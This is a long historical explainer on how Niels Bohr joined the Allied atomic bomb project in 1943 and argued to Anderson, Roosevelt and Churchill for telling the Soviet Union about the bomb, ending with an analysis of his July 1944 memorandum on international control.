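# How Niels Bohr came to argue for telling the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb, 1943 to 1944

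## How did Bohr get from occupied Denmark into the bomb project, and what did he do there?

Niels Bohr (1885–1962) was a Danish physicist and, after Albert Einstein, probably the most famous scientist of his day. He proposed a model of the atom based on quantum theory in 1913 and won the Nobel Prize in 1922. His institute at the University of Copenhagen drew theoretical physicists from around the world, and after 1933 it sheltered colleagues who had fled Hitler's Germany. During the Second World War Bohr joined the Allied effort to build an atomic bomb. He also tried to persuade American and British leaders to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb in confidence before they finished it, so that talks on controlling such weapons could start while the three countries were still allies.

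Bohr did not know the bomb project existed until October 1943. He had good scientific reasons, some from his own work, for thinking that nobody could build an atomic bomb in time to use it in the war.

### Fission and the rare isotope

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus into two lighter ones, which releases a lot of energy. Late in 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons, the uncharged particles in atomic nuclei, and found barium, an element with about half the mass of uranium. Over Christmas their former colleague Lise Meitner, by then a refugee in Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch, who worked at Bohr's institute, realised that the uranium nucleus must have split. Bohr took the news to the United States a few weeks later. If each fission also released enough neutrons, they could split more nuclei in a chain reaction.

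Bohr's own contribution came out of an argument at breakfast in Princeton on 5 February 1939, which the physicist Jeremy Bernstein describes in Inference. The Czech physicist George Placzek told Bohr that his picture of fission must be nonsense. Bohr used the same model of the nucleus to explain both neutron capture and fission, but uranium captured neutrons especially readily at an energy of about 25 electron volts, and fission showed no such peak. Bohr left the room in some agitation and soon announced that he understood everything. Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of one element that differ in mass. More than 99 percent of it is uranium-238, and nearly all the rest is uranium-235. Bohr's explanation was that uranium-238 did the capturing and uranium-235 the splitting, so the two processes did not have to peak at the same energy.

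Bohr could also explain why the isotopes behaved differently. He pictured a heavy nucleus as a drop of liquid that breaks in two if it wobbles hard enough. When uranium-235 absorbs a neutron, it becomes uranium-236, which has even numbers of both protons and neutrons. Such nuclei are more tightly bound, so the arriving neutron releases more energy, and even a slow neutron releases enough to break the drop. Uranium-238 becomes uranium-239, which gains less energy from the capture and stays whole. Bohr dated his letter to the *Physical Review* 7 February, two days after the breakfast. It was about a page and a half long and contained no equations.

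Anyone who wanted a uranium bomb would therefore have to separate uranium-235 in quantity from an isotope with the same chemistry and almost the same weight. According to Bernstein, Bohr concluded with relief that nobody could produce such a weapon. He later remarked that separating enough uranium-235 would take the resources of an entire country. Physicists also did not yet know whether fission by fast neutrons released enough new neutrons, quickly enough, for an explosion. They learned that it did only in 1943 and 1944, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the American physicist who directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, recalled in a 1964 talk (transcript in Meade (2023), *J. Robert Oppenheimer*). Finn Aaserud (2006) reports in *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'* that Bohr, in lectures just before the German invasion of Denmark in April 1940, held that a bomb was out of reach for the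 foreseeable future.

### The programmes behind the secrecy

In Britain, refugees including the physicist Rudolf Peierls were the first to push for work on a bomb. A scientific committee code-named MAUD reported in July 1941 on using uranium for a bomb. According to *The British Mission* (Fakley, 1983), Churchill had decided to go ahead before the official recommendations reached him. The programme took the cover name Tube Alloys. W. A. Akers, a manager from Imperial Chemical Industries, ran its technical side, and Sir John Anderson, a senior minister who was Chancellor of the Exchequer by the time Bohr met him, guided its policy.

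The United States had industry to spare for building an atomic bomb and was safer from bombing than Britain, and its Manhattan Project soon outgrew the British programme. The Americans also began to share less with their partners, and relations "got a bit sticky", as Oppenheimer put it. Roosevelt and Churchill repaired the partnership at Quebec in August 1943. Under the secret Quebec Agreement, British and Canadian scientists would join the work in America, and the American and British governments would consult each other on its political and military aspects and share the available uranium. The two governments also promised not to tell any third party about the project without each other's consent, so neither leader could properly have approached Moscow alone.

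Bohr's son Aage, also a physicist, recalled in *The War Years and the Prospects Raised by the Atomic Weapons* (1967) that the occupation had cut them off completely from Allied work in Copenhagen, but that they heard rumours about German work. In the autumn of 1941 Werner Heisenberg, once Bohr's close younger colleague and now a leading figure in German uranium research, came to Copenhagen and privately raised the military uses of atomic energy with him. Bohr said little and expressed doubt because of the technical difficulties. He came away with the impression that Heisenberg thought atomic weapons could decide the war if it lasted long enough. The family's *Notes in Erik Bohr's handwriting, 1954*, written down by another of his sons, add that Bohr tried at once to warn England through Sweden. He later learned that his Swedish friends had passed the message on so clumsily that nobody in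 London understood it. Heisenberg's purpose in visiting is still disputed, but Bohr took the German interest seriously while doubting that anything would come of it soon.

### The invitation and the escape

Early in 1943 James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron and was a leader of the British bomb work, invited Bohr to Britain in a microscopic message hidden in a hole bored into a pair of keys. Chadwick mentioned only "a particular problem" on which Bohr could be of great help. Bohr had no doubt what the problem was, according to TWZ's *The Nuclear Scientist And The Warplane That Became Britain's Most Unlikely Airliner*, but he declined. He still thought a bomb was impracticable, and he believed he could do more good in Denmark, where he also felt responsible for his institute and the refugees he had taken in. About two months later he told Chadwick that, based on new information, he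 believed Germany had the means to develop a reactor using uranium and heavy water, but he still stayed in Denmark.

Bohr decided to leave Denmark in late September, when the German authorities prepared to round up the country's Jews. His mother came from a Jewish family, and he received a warning that the Germans were about to arrest him. In the last days of the month he and his wife Margrethe crossed to Sweden in a small boat. Thousands of other Danish Jews escaped the same way, and Bohr pressed the Swedes to give them all sanctuary. The British repeated their invitation, and this time he accepted.

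A British civil airline flew unarmed Mosquitos, which were fast wooden bombers, between Stockholm and Leuchars in Scotland. Bohr travelled in the bomb bay, which had room for one passenger. The crew gave him a helmet with earphones so they could tell him when to turn on his oxygen. The helmet was too small for his unusually large head, so he didn't hear the instruction and fainted as the aircraft climbed. He was conscious but weak when he got out at Leuchars.

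The better evidence puts this flight on 6 October, when Bohr had been in Sweden for about a week and was a day short of turning 58. TWZ gives that date and identifies the aircraft by its registration, G-AGGG. The historical paper *The Occupation of Niels Bohr's Institute* places Bohr in London three days before the *New York Times* ran an article about him on 9 October, which is also 6 October. A contributor to the aviation forum thread *BOAC Mosquitoes* gives the same date and aircraft, but has Bohr leaving at half past six in the evening, while TWZ has him leaving at half past six in the morning, so the hour is uncertain. Oppenheimer, speaking from memory two decades later, put the flight three weeks after the boat crossing, which would mean about 20 October.

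### What he learned in London

Chadwick told Bohr what the Americans were building. A huge plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, would separate the uranium isotopes by diffusion, and other machines there would sort uranium atoms by sending them through a vacuum. Reactors were going up at Hanford, in Washington State, to make plutonium, and a secret site in New Mexico would make the bombs. Oppenheimer said in lectures in 1963 and 1964 that all this seemed "completely fantastic" to Bohr. The New York Review of Books later published a shortened version of the lectures.

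Bohr's surprise is understandable. He had been right in 1939 about how hard it would be to separate uranium-235, but had not foreseen that a government would pay to do it in the middle of a war. Plutonium offered a way around the difficulty. A reactor makes it from the common isotope, uranium-238, and because plutonium is a different element, chemical methods can separate it from the uranium. Bohr's theory of fission suggested that it would split as readily as uranium-235. In his 1950 open letter to the United Nations, excerpted by the Nuclear Museum, Bohr wrote that he had not known about the joint American and British project until he reached England.

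Bohr changed his mind at once. Aaserud writes that the briefing convinced him that a bomb might be ready within months. In fact, the first test came some 21 months later, in July 1945. Expecting a bomb so soon would help explain why Bohr immediately began talking to Anderson, who proved sympathetic, about how it would affect relations between the Allies after the war.

The British wanted Bohr because they were about to send a small group of scientists to join an American project far larger than anything they could build at home, and their influence there would depend largely on the quality of those scientists. Chadwick hoped Bohr's standing would add to the British contribution. Anderson asked him both to help the project succeed and to strengthen Britain's position in it. Bohr agreed to go as a member of the British group.

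Oppenheimer described three purposes for Bohr's trip. The cover story, which was true but incomplete, was that Bohr was promoting postwar scientific cooperation between countries. Secretly, he was there to help with the bomb. "Most secretly of all", and with Anderson's agreement, he came to argue for his political idea.

### "Nicholas Baker" at Los Alamos

He travelled on a British passport in the name of Nicholas Baker, according to Michael Perrin, a Tube Alloys official who helped arrange his journeys. Perrin's tribute was printed with *Niels Bohr*, the obituary in The Times. Bohr's son Aage, who came as his assistant, travelled as James Baker. General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the Manhattan Project, met Bohr in New York in December 1943 and took him to a hotel under the false name. But Bohr's luggage had his real name in plain view, according to Heather McClenahan's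 *Nobel Laureate Niels Bohr Brought Winter Cheer To Los Alamos*.

Groves also had security agents follow the family, and one of their reports survives in a memorandum of 5 February 1944. The museum reproduces part of it as *Bohr's Safety*, and *What did Bohr do at Los Alamos?*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein (2015), quotes more. The agent found father and son "extremely absent-minded" and likely to cross city streets as if they were walking in a wood. Once, they set off diagonally across a busy junction against a red light, and a second agent, named Maiers, blocked half of the traffic with his car.

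Bohr's first visit to Los Alamos lasted from the end of December 1943 until 17 January 1944. He never joined the resident staff, but he returned for several long stays as a consultant. The average age at the laboratory was 29. Many of the senior people had studied with Bohr in Copenhagen, and they called him Uncle Nick.

His first business there concerned a drawing he had brought, which he and Groves both feared might show a German atomic weapon. Groves insisted that Oppenheimer call a meeting about it as soon as Bohr arrived, and on 31 December the physicists passed the drawing round the table. Bernstein, who later talked to several of those present, gives this account in a letter to The New York Review of Books. Hans Bethe and Edward Teller, two of the laboratory's leading theorists, analysed the design, and the Los Alamos scientists judged it to be a reactor. A reactor keeps a chain reaction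 going at a steady rate, whereas a bomb has to complete one before it blows itself apart, so the drawing was not evidence that Germany had a workable weapon. Oppenheimer connected the drawing with Heisenberg, but nobody Bernstein spoke to was certain that Heisenberg had made it. The original has disappeared, so the question will probably remain unanswered.

Bohr's main scientific work at Los Alamos was on fission, the subject of his 1939 letter. The physicists there had been so busy with practical problems that they had neglected it, so some of their predictions were shaky. They could not reliably say, for example, how a neutron's energy affected the odds that a nucleus would split rather than simply capture it. Bohr's interest prompted new theory and experiments. According to the Manhattan District History, the project's official account, his work "cleared up many questions that were left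 unanswered before". He also improved the laboratory's understanding of the material that surrounds the explosive core, and he pushed his colleagues to reconsider other ways of setting off the bomb. The review confirmed the method they had already chosen.

Bohr's most direct contribution to the weapon concerned the initiator, which supplies the first neutrons at the right instant to start the chain reaction. Robert Bacher, who headed the division responsible for it, described the episode in a 1984 interview that Wellerstein quotes. Enrico Fermi, who had built the first reactor, had turned against the initiator and "every second day or so" came up with a new reason why it would fail. Bacher suspected that Fermi was troubled by the whole project and had fixed on the one part he could examine. He complained to Oppenheimer and proposed asking Bohr for an independent opinion. Bohr and Aage spent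 about two days reviewing all the group's work. Bohr told Bacher that he thought the device would work and then, at Bacher's request, talked to Fermi. Bacher said this made a great difference because Fermi was hearing it from someone outside the group who had no design of his own to defend.

Bacher's memory may have been a little generous on that last point. Wellerstein found a list of laboratory talks from May 1945 in which one of three competing initiator designs is listed under Bohr's alias, Nicholas Baker. The laboratory chose a different design. It is unclear whether Bohr proposed his before or after he reassured Fermi, but the list shows that he worked on the problem himself as well as judging other people's designs.

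### How much did the work matter?

Bohr later played down his work on the bomb. In 1950 he told a fellow physicist that he had spent most of his time in America trying to prevent a nuclear arms race. "That is why I went to America," he said, and "They didn't need my help in making the atom bomb."

Wellerstein thinks the second remark is probably true but irrelevant, because the project could have survived the loss of almost any one person. By that standard, hardly anyone helped build the bomb. He points out that when Bohr argued for controlling the bomb after the war, he never cited his own part in making it. Wellerstein thinks this is why many people suppose that Bohr contributed little at Los Alamos beyond encouragement and awkward questions.

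The evidence that Bohr did real technical work is good. The District History and the list of talks date from the time or shortly after it, and Bacher, though he was recalling events forty years later, had been responsible for the component in question. Wellerstein also points to a sentence in the passage on Bohr that was still blacked out when he wrote, seven decades after the war. This is weaker evidence, because the deletion shows that the subject was sensitive but gives little indication of how much Bohr had contributed to it. Bohr probably made a useful contribution to a bomb that others would have finished without him. The first remark also needs correcting, because Bohr had agreed to Anderson's request to help the project succeed, and he did help.

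Oppenheimer would have agreed with Bohr that technical work was not his main contribution. He said Bohr took "a very lively technical interest", but that his real function for almost everyone at the laboratory was to give them hope: "He made the enterprise seem hopeful, when many were not free of misgiving." That first winter was hard, with streets that alternated between ice and mud and serious trouble with the bomb design. Bohr spoke with contempt of Hitler, who had thought he could enslave Europe for a thousand years with a few hundred tanks and planes. He also spoke of his hope that things would turn out well, and that the habit of cooperation among scientists would help. Oppenheimer said they "all wanted to believe" it.

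Oppenheimer also remembered that Bohr's first serious question on reaching Los Alamos was "Is it really big enough?" He is the only witness to it, and he was recalling it some twenty years later. He told the story to illustrate Bohr's conviction that the bomb, if it worked, would transform war and the situation of the world. Bohr wanted to know whether the bomb was so destructive that governments would have to change how they dealt with one another, which a somewhat larger explosive would not have forced them to do. Oppenheimer was not sure that it had been big enough at the time, but he said that "it did finally get to be."

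## How did Bohr's idea reach Roosevelt and Churchill before it was written down?

Under the Quebec Agreement, neither Roosevelt nor Churchill could tell the Soviet Union about the bomb without the other's consent, so Bohr had to persuade both. He was a refugee with no political position in either country, and even his admirers found him hard to follow. Between October 1943 and May 1944, he depended on a few intermediaries to reach them.

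### Anderson and the letter of 16 February

The most important of these was Sir John Anderson. As the minister in charge of Tube Alloys, he knew as much about the bomb as anyone in the British government, and he had been the main British negotiator of the Quebec Agreement. He had also done postgraduate work on uranium chemistry, so he could follow the science. Norman Brook, a senior civil servant, said that Churchill treated Anderson as "a friendly power of equal status" (quoted in Hymans, 2009, *Britain and Hiroshima*).

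Bohr and Anderson talked several times in Anderson's office before Bohr left for America. On 16 February 1944, after his first stay at Los Alamos, Bohr wrote Anderson a detailed letter. He reported on the laboratory's progress and argued that the bomb required "a new approach to the problem of international relationship". He thought the bomb should also make such an approach easier, because the Allies would urgently need to trust one another. According to Oppenheimer, Bohr referred discreetly to the possibility of much more powerful thermonuclear bombs, which would fuse light nuclei.

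Historians disagree about whether Bohr or Anderson first raised the idea of international control. Bohr wrote that Anderson had confided his own concern at their last meeting in London, and that since then "such problems have continually been in my mind". Hymans concludes that Anderson set Bohr thinking about international control, but one courteous sentence to a patron is weak evidence for that. Oppenheimer, in lectures published by The New York Review of Books, described Bohr explaining his whole case to Anderson while Bohr was still in England. Margaret Gowing, the official historian of British atomic energy, also wrote that Bohr had started the debate.

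The historians' sources may explain some of the difference. Gowing drew on the papers that Bohr and his son Aage kept during their exile, according to the American Institute of Physics's catalogue entry for the *Niels Bohr political papers, 1939-1962*. Hymans relies mainly on British government files, in which Anderson is naturally more prominent. The letter shows that Anderson was worried about the problem before Bohr went to America, but not who raised it first.

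Anderson also had his own reasons for taking up the idea. Britain, unlike the United States, had a generous agreement to share military technology with the Soviet Union, and the Tube Alloys files include a note of 8 March 1944 on what Britain was obliged to pass on. Hymans adds that British officials generally liked durable international institutions because these gave a weakening country more influence than its strength alone would have. Still, Anderson seems to have been sincerely committed to the idea. Oppenheimer recalled that a few months before Anderson died, Anderson told him he had never been reconciled to the rejection of Bohr's advice.

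### Halifax's private help

Bohr's main British contact in Washington was the ambassador, Lord Halifax, a former Foreign Secretary and one of the few British officials who knew about the bomb. Bohr was eager to speak to Roosevelt directly. In late January 1944 Akers, the technical head of Tube Alloys, assured London that Bohr had agreed to let Halifax guide him in everything he did.

Halifax and his deputy, Sir Ronald Campbell, then tried to find out exactly what Bohr was proposing. Halifax told Anderson on 18 February that it had taken "a lot of work with B" to understand how he thought, but that they had succeeded fairly well. He was convinced enough to write that Bohr's ideas called for "very urgent and deep consideration" by Churchill and Anderson.

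But neither Halifax nor Anderson would back Bohr officially. Aaserud reports that they thought it was the wrong time to do so, though they were willing to advise him in private. The likely reason is that an ambassador who put the idea to Roosevelt would have been speaking for Churchill, who had not agreed to it. Bohr could approach the Americans as a private person, and Halifax could disown the approach if it went badly.

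### Frankfurter and the message from Roosevelt

The private route was through Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice and close adviser to Roosevelt, whom Bohr had known before the war. In one version of his lectures, Oppenheimer said that Bohr met Frankfurter again through both Halifax and the Danish envoy, Henrik Kauffmann. In the transcript edited by Meade, Oppenheimer credited only Kauffmann.

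Frankfurter had no clearance to know about the bomb, but he had already heard about it. In *Bush's Memo of Conference*, Vannevar Bush (1944), one of the President's chief science advisers, described telling Roosevelt how he thought this had happened. He recalled that some of the project's physicists had been "somewhat disgruntled" and that a man whose name he had forgotten had tried to see the President. "Yes, he saw my wife," Roosevelt said. The same man had been in touch with Frankfurter, and Bush had no doubt that Frankfurter had learned of the project from him, if not from others as well. Bush inferred this after the fact, but it fits Aaserud's account, in which Frankfurter indicated that he knew about the project before Bohr told him his ideas. If so, Bohr did not give away the bomb's existence, though he still discussed it with someone who was not authorised to hear about it.

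General Groves seems to have missed all this, although his agents had followed Bohr and even reported on how he crossed the street. Bush asked Groves about it in September 1944 and wrote in his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that Groves could tell him nothing more about how Bohr had got in touch with Frankfurter.

Early in 1944 Frankfurter talked to Roosevelt about Bohr's ideas. He told Bohr afterwards that the President was impressed, and gave him a message to take to London. The earliest version of the message is in Bohr's letter to Churchill of 22 May 1944, which the Nuclear Museum reproduces as *Bohr Letter to Churchill*. According to the letter, Roosevelt was "deeply occupied in his own mind" with the consequences of the project. He saw in it "grave dangers, but also unique opportunities", and hoped to find ways of handling it together with Churchill for the benefit of all mankind.

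Bohr had only Frankfurter's word for this message, since he was not present at the conversation with Roosevelt. When he wrote to Churchill, he was careful to say that "the President's friend" had entrusted him with it. Later accounts link the message more directly to Roosevelt. Aaserud writes that Roosevelt wanted to discuss the postwar situation with Churchill on the basis of Bohr's ideas, and Oppenheimer said that Bohr had told Churchill he came with a message from the President himself. That September, Roosevelt gave a quite different account of his talk with Frankfurter.

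Even if Frankfurter reported the conversation accurately, Roosevelt had not promised much. The message, as Bohr wrote it down, offered Churchill a conversation about the bomb's future but contained nothing about the Soviet Union or early disclosure. Roosevelt could have wanted that conversation without accepting Bohr's proposal.

The date of Frankfurter's talk with Roosevelt also bears on who was directing Bohr. Bohr's letter shows that he had already brought Frankfurter's message to London by May 1944, so his contact with Frankfurter did not begin as a response to Churchill's rejection of him. Hymans, who argues that British officials carefully stage-managed Bohr's diplomacy, places the approach to Frankfurter later, in the summer of 1944, as a way for Anderson to get round Churchill after that rejection. The archives do support Hymans's broader point that Bohr had a great deal of official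 help.

Bohr could also have gone to the Americans who supervised the project. Hymans cites the historian James Hershberg, who thinks Bohr would have had a much warmer hearing if he had first briefed James Conant, Bush's colleague. Hymans thinks this is probably right, but points out that Churchill insisted on keeping the subject between himself and Roosevelt, so the British officials helping Bohr had to try to reach the two leaders themselves.

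### Anderson asks Churchill twice

While Bohr was in America, Anderson raised the question directly with Churchill. In a minute of 21 March 1944, he wrote that the alternatives in the long run were international control or a nuclear arms race, starting very soon, between the Soviet Union on one side and the British and Americans on the other. He wrote that he was "convinced" control was better.

His practical requests were more modest. He wanted Churchill to tell the War Cabinet, the three ministers responsible for the armed services and the Chiefs of Staff about the bomb. He proposed that the Foreign Secretary organise a committee to study control. He then cautiously raised the possibility that Britain and the United States might invite the Russians "in the near future" to help design the scheme. He added that Lord Cherwell agreed with him. Cherwell, born Frederick Lindemann, was an Oxford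 physicist and Churchill's completely trusted scientific adviser.

Churchill refused even to let more people know about the bomb. Beside Anderson's request he wrote "What can they do about it?", and he replied "I do not agree." The reply survives in a minute that Cherwell wrote in January 1953, when Churchill, Prime Minister again, asked to be reminded how the decision to use the bomb had come about. The historian Peter Hennessy quotes it in *The Nuclear Certificate*. Cherwell remembered that the decision had "perturbed" Anderson. He described Anderson's minute only as a request to tell more ministers, and in the passages Hennessy quotes he did not mention control or the Russians. Anderson tried again, more urgently, on 27 April, and Churchill refused again.

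Churchill gave little explanation for his refusals, but they fit his practice of treating Tube Alloys as a matter for the Prime Minister and not for the Cabinet. Hennessy notes that after one briefing in February 1945 the King's private secretary knew far more about the bomb than anyone in the War Cabinet except Churchill and Anderson. Anderson therefore had no committee where he could raise the subject and few ministers he could recruit. He had to change Churchill's mind, and in April 1944 he and his allies began trying to arrange for Bohr to meet him.

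### An invitation from Moscow

Bohr had returned to London in April, officially for technical consultations with Anderson. A letter from the Russian physicist Peter Kapitza was waiting for him at the Soviet embassy.

Kapitza had worked in Cambridge with Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus and had taught Bohr. In 1934, when Kapitza was in the Soviet Union for his summer holiday, the authorities stopped him from returning to England. Rutherford asked Bohr to sign a joint appeal from European scientists. Bohr, who already preferred to approach powerful people privately, replied that this might offend the Russians and that a personal appeal from one scientist they respected would be better. Four years later, when another Soviet physicist, Lev Landau, disappeared, Bohr wrote directly to Stalin.

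Kapitza had written after hearing of Bohr's escape to Sweden, so the letter was some months old. He invited Bohr to the Soviet Union, saying that life there had been hard but scientists could work again, and that Bohr would be at home among his colleagues. Kapitza's son later told the broadcaster WGBH that a Soviet diplomat had passed the letter on with the full knowledge of the British. The son thought Bohr had received it about a week before meeting Churchill, but according to Aaserud it was the first thing Bohr had to deal with in England.

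Bohr and the British secret service agreed that Kapitza might be inviting him, in veiled terms, to join a Soviet bomb project, and they worked closely together on the reply. Bohr wrote warmly that he regretted he could not come for the time being. He repeated the cover story from his American trip, that he was in Britain and America to prepare for scientific cooperation after the war, and revealed nothing about the bomb.

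Bohr took the letter as a sign that the Russians were interested in the practical uses of nuclear energy. That would have strengthened his case, since there was less to gain by hiding the bomb from a government that was already working on one. But the letter also made him easier to suspect, because he was about to ask Churchill to tell the Soviet government about the bomb a few weeks after receiving an invitation to Moscow.

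### Half an hour with Churchill

Bohr's supporters in London worked hard to get him a meeting with Churchill. Jan Smuts, the South African leader and an old confidant of Churchill's, wrote to the Prime Minister on Bohr's behalf. So did Sir Henry Dale, the President of the Royal Society, who was cleared to know about the bomb. Cherwell delivered Dale's letter by hand. These men were less united on what should happen next. Oppenheimer recalled that, after talking it over with Smuts, they concluded only that Churchill and Roosevelt should discuss the future when they next met.

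In a separate letter to Cherwell on 11 May, Dale worried that a "desperately preoccupied" Prime Minister would not understand Bohr, with his "mild, philosophical vagueness of expression, and his inarticulate whisper". He wanted Bohr to write a short, clear summary that Cherwell could give Churchill in advance.

Dale had good reason to worry. Oppenheimer remembered seeing Groves walk stiffly and with a limp after accompanying Bohr to Los Alamos by train. When Oppenheimer asked what had happened, Groves said, "I have been listening to Bohr."

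Bohr and Cherwell met Churchill for half an hour on 16 May 1944, three weeks before the Allied landings in Normandy. Churchill kept interrupting Bohr to talk to Cherwell about other things. Oppenheimer described Churchill and Cherwell bickering while Bohr could hardly speak. Bohr later called the meeting "terrible" and said Churchill "scolded us like two schoolboys". At the end, Bohr asked whether he might send a letter explaining his views. Churchill said he would be honoured to receive a letter from Bohr, "but not about politics".

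Some of the blame may belong to Cherwell. Oppenheimer said that Cherwell did nothing to prepare Churchill because he did not revere Bohr enough to think the meeting worth Churchill's time. Hymans sees Cherwell's presence as a strong signal to Churchill that Bohr was not speaking only for himself. Both could be right, since Cherwell could have supported the proposal without telling Churchill much about what Bohr would say. Churchill later reproached Cherwell for bringing Bohr to see him, according to Brown in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*.

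Churchill would probably have refused Bohr even if Bohr had not whispered and no invasion had been coming. Anderson had made much the same case on paper, in plain official English, and Churchill had rejected it twice in the previous eight weeks.

### The letter of 22 May

Bohr wrote to Churchill six days later. He technically met Churchill's condition by presenting the letter as a brief report on his impressions of the project, and much of it describes the American laboratories and factories. He compared the physicists to alchemists who had at last learned to make something more precious than gold, and called the work "a far deeper interference with the natural course of events" than anything people had attempted before.

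He then used technical facts to raise the political question. He wrote that decisions belonged to statesmen alone, and that scientists could only supply the facts those decisions might depend on. One such fact was that the project had taken much less effort than experts might have expected. Another was that the work kept turning up ways to make the materials more easily and the weapons more powerful. Bohr said these facts had an obvious bearing on a possible competition over the weapon and on the problem of controlling it. He left Churchill to infer that other countries could probably build one too.

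The end of the letter suggests what had gone wrong at the meeting. Bohr feared that he "may not have given you the right impression" of his confidential conversation in Washington. He wrote that he had not meant to comment on how the statesmen had arranged the joint project, and that everywhere he went he had found people convinced that hope for the future lay in British and American friendship. Apparently Churchill had taken Bohr's report from Washington as a criticism of the partnership that Churchill had secured at Quebec. If so, Bohr had managed to deliver Frankfurter's message on 16 May, and it had done harm. He now repeated the message in writing, without naming Frankfurter.

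The letter was a tactful attempt to repair the meeting, but it left out Bohr's proposal. He did not mention the Soviet Union or ask Churchill to tell anyone about the bomb, and no one could have worked out from the letter alone what he wanted Churchill to do. Oppenheimer knew of no reply.

Anderson got slightly further in June, when he asked Churchill to at least discuss "the post-war problem" with Roosevelt at their next meeting and Churchill agreed. According to Hymans, Anderson and his colleagues decided that Churchill would take the subject seriously only if Roosevelt raised it, and they encouraged Bohr to seek a meeting with the President. Bohr returned to the United States and spoke again with Frankfurter, who urged him to set out his views in a memorandum for Roosevelt. Bohr put everything else aside to write it.

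## What did the memorandum of July 1944 argue?

Bohr dated the memorandum 3 July 1944. It ran to eight pages, according to Aaserud, and Frankfurter passed it on to Roosevelt. In 1950 Bohr published its political passages, fifteen paragraphs of fewer than 900 words in total, in his *Open Letter to the United Nations*. He left out a survey of the science because it was public knowledge by then.

The full text is in the US National Archives, on microfilm of the Manhattan Project's top-secret correspondence, in a folder called "Miscellaneous". Wellerstein, in *Documents from Restricted Data*, quotes a sentence from the part Bohr left out, about a "fantastic dream" coming true in secret laboratories in "the most solitary regions of the States". Bohr's letter to Churchill of 22 May contains almost the same sentence, so the survey probably covered similar material. Bohr also explained in that letter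 that physicists all over the world had understood the principles in outline before the war.

Bohr chose the published passages himself, for a public appeal during the Cold War, and he may have shortened them. In one passage he wrote that waiting might forfeit the opportunities of the moment. The next published paragraph begins "In view of these eventualities", but it is not clear which eventualities he meant, so some text may be missing between the two. He doesn't seem to have rewritten what he kept, because the memorandum and the letter to Churchill are nearly word for word the same where they overlap.

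### A lead that would not last

Bohr began by saying that the Allies were making a weapon that would "completely change all future conditions of warfare". He set aside how soon it would be ready and what part it might play in the war, because he was concerned with what would happen afterwards. He argued that unless governments agreed in time on how to control the active materials (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction), even a great advantage would be temporary and might be outweighed by a "perpetual menace to human security".

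Bohr called the advantage temporary for technical reasons. He repeated what he had told Churchill in May, that the project had taken less effort than expected and that the work kept revealing ways to make the materials more easily and intensify their effects. Other countries would therefore find a bomb easier to build than the Americans had, and later bombs would be more powerful. The phrase about intensifying effects probably covers thermonuclear weapons. Oppenheimer said in the lectures published by The New York Review of Books that Bohr referred to these weapons discreetly when he wrote to Roosevelt and Churchill, as he had with Anderson.

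Bohr put the point more strongly in a supplementary memorandum dated 24 March 1945, which he also quoted in the open letter. He wrote that, "probably within the very near future", simpler methods might bring such weapons within reach of "any nation possessing great industrial resources".

Bohr was well qualified to judge this, since he had seen the laboratories and knew the physics. But the published passages contain no figures for how long the lead would last or what a second country would have to spend. Twenty years later, Oppenheimer thought Bohr had expected the work to become easier than it had. This does little to weaken the argument, because even a ten-year lead is temporary. It matters more for the timing, since a statesman who expected a ten-year lead had less reason to act in the middle of a war.

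In his abstract for the Open World Conference (2025) in Copenhagen, Ole Wæver also argues that Bohr's case depended on technical knowledge. In Wæver's view, Bohr's deep understanding of nuclear energy let him predict that a race for national advantage would be pointless. Wæver thinks anyone applying the argument to another technology, such as artificial intelligence, would need to understand that field equally well, because openness does not always make a dangerous technology safer.

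### Openness in return for security

Bohr wrote that "no kind of customary measures" would be enough to control the active materials. Earlier arms treaties had limited weapons such as battleships, which are hard to build in secret. A government could sign a treaty on atomic bombs and then secretly prepare for an arms race. Bohr thought that to prevent this, countries would have to exchange information and be open about their industry, "including military preparations".

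Bohr admitted that governments would hardly consider these concessions in ordinary times, but he thought they might make them if everyone received "a compensating guarantee of common security" in return. Each country would give up the ability to arm in secret and gain the assurance that no other country was doing so. His claim that inspectors would need to see inside factories was mostly technical. He had much less evidence for the political claim that governments would let them in, even for so large a reward.

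In March 1945 Bohr described how international control would work. Every major technical enterprise, military or industrial, would have to be open to it, and everyone would have access to full information about scientific discoveries. Experts appointed by the governments would work out the details. A standing committee of experts, attached to an international security organisation, would keep track of new developments and recommend changes to the controls. The organisation would decide, on the committee's advice, when countries could use atomic energy in industry, with safeguards to stop anyone from assembling active material "in an explosive state".

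This scheme is in tension with Bohr's first premise, because inspectors would have more places to watch if the materials became easier to make. Bohr answered that making them would always take a special kind of effort, whatever the technical refinements, and that this would "greatly facilitate" control. Both claims can be true, because a plant can become cheaper and still be conspicuous, but he didn't explain in the published passages what would make it conspicuous. He added the condition that countries must guarantee the right of supervision, and getting them to do so was the main political difficulty.

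Oppenheimer recalled that Bohr was "quite absolute" about the need for openness but did not want to abolish privacy. In the transcript edited by Meade, Oppenheimer said that Bohr would have left room for individual rights and for "the quiet processes of government and management", and that only what could threaten the world's security had to be open to the world.

Bohr later changed his mind about the order of the steps. In *Niels Bohr, the man* (1985), the physicist John Wheeler, who had worked with Bohr on the theory of fission, wrote that in 1944 Bohr wanted an agreement on control first, with openness between nations to follow. By 1950, according to Wheeler, he wanted openness first, as a condition for control. Wheeler is right that the first step changed. In the open letter, Bohr wrote that the failure of negotiations at the United Nations had convinced him of the need for "a decisive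 initial step towards openness". But openness was already essential to his plan in July 1944, when he expected governments to concede it as part of an agreement on control. The phrase "open world" came later and does not appear in the published wartime passages.

### Why the bomb might make agreement easier

Bohr wrote that completing the bomb would seem to require "a new approach to the problems of international relationship" and, because mutual confidence was so urgently needed, should also make that approach easier. He called this "the main point of the argument", and he had written nearly the same thing to Anderson in February.

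The first half follows from Bohr's earlier steps, since governments would need extraordinary measures if ordinary ones could not control the bomb. But those measures could be necessary and still be impossible, so the second half does not follow. Bohr was hopeful because the danger would be common to all. Countries that disagreed on nearly everything else would each have a strong interest in avoiding an atomic arms race, and might accept inspection to prevent one even if they would refuse it for any lesser purpose. In March 1945 he added that the problem was so new that governments could approach it without prejudice. He thought that agreement on it might help them settle older disputes, "where history and traditions have fostered divergent viewpoints".

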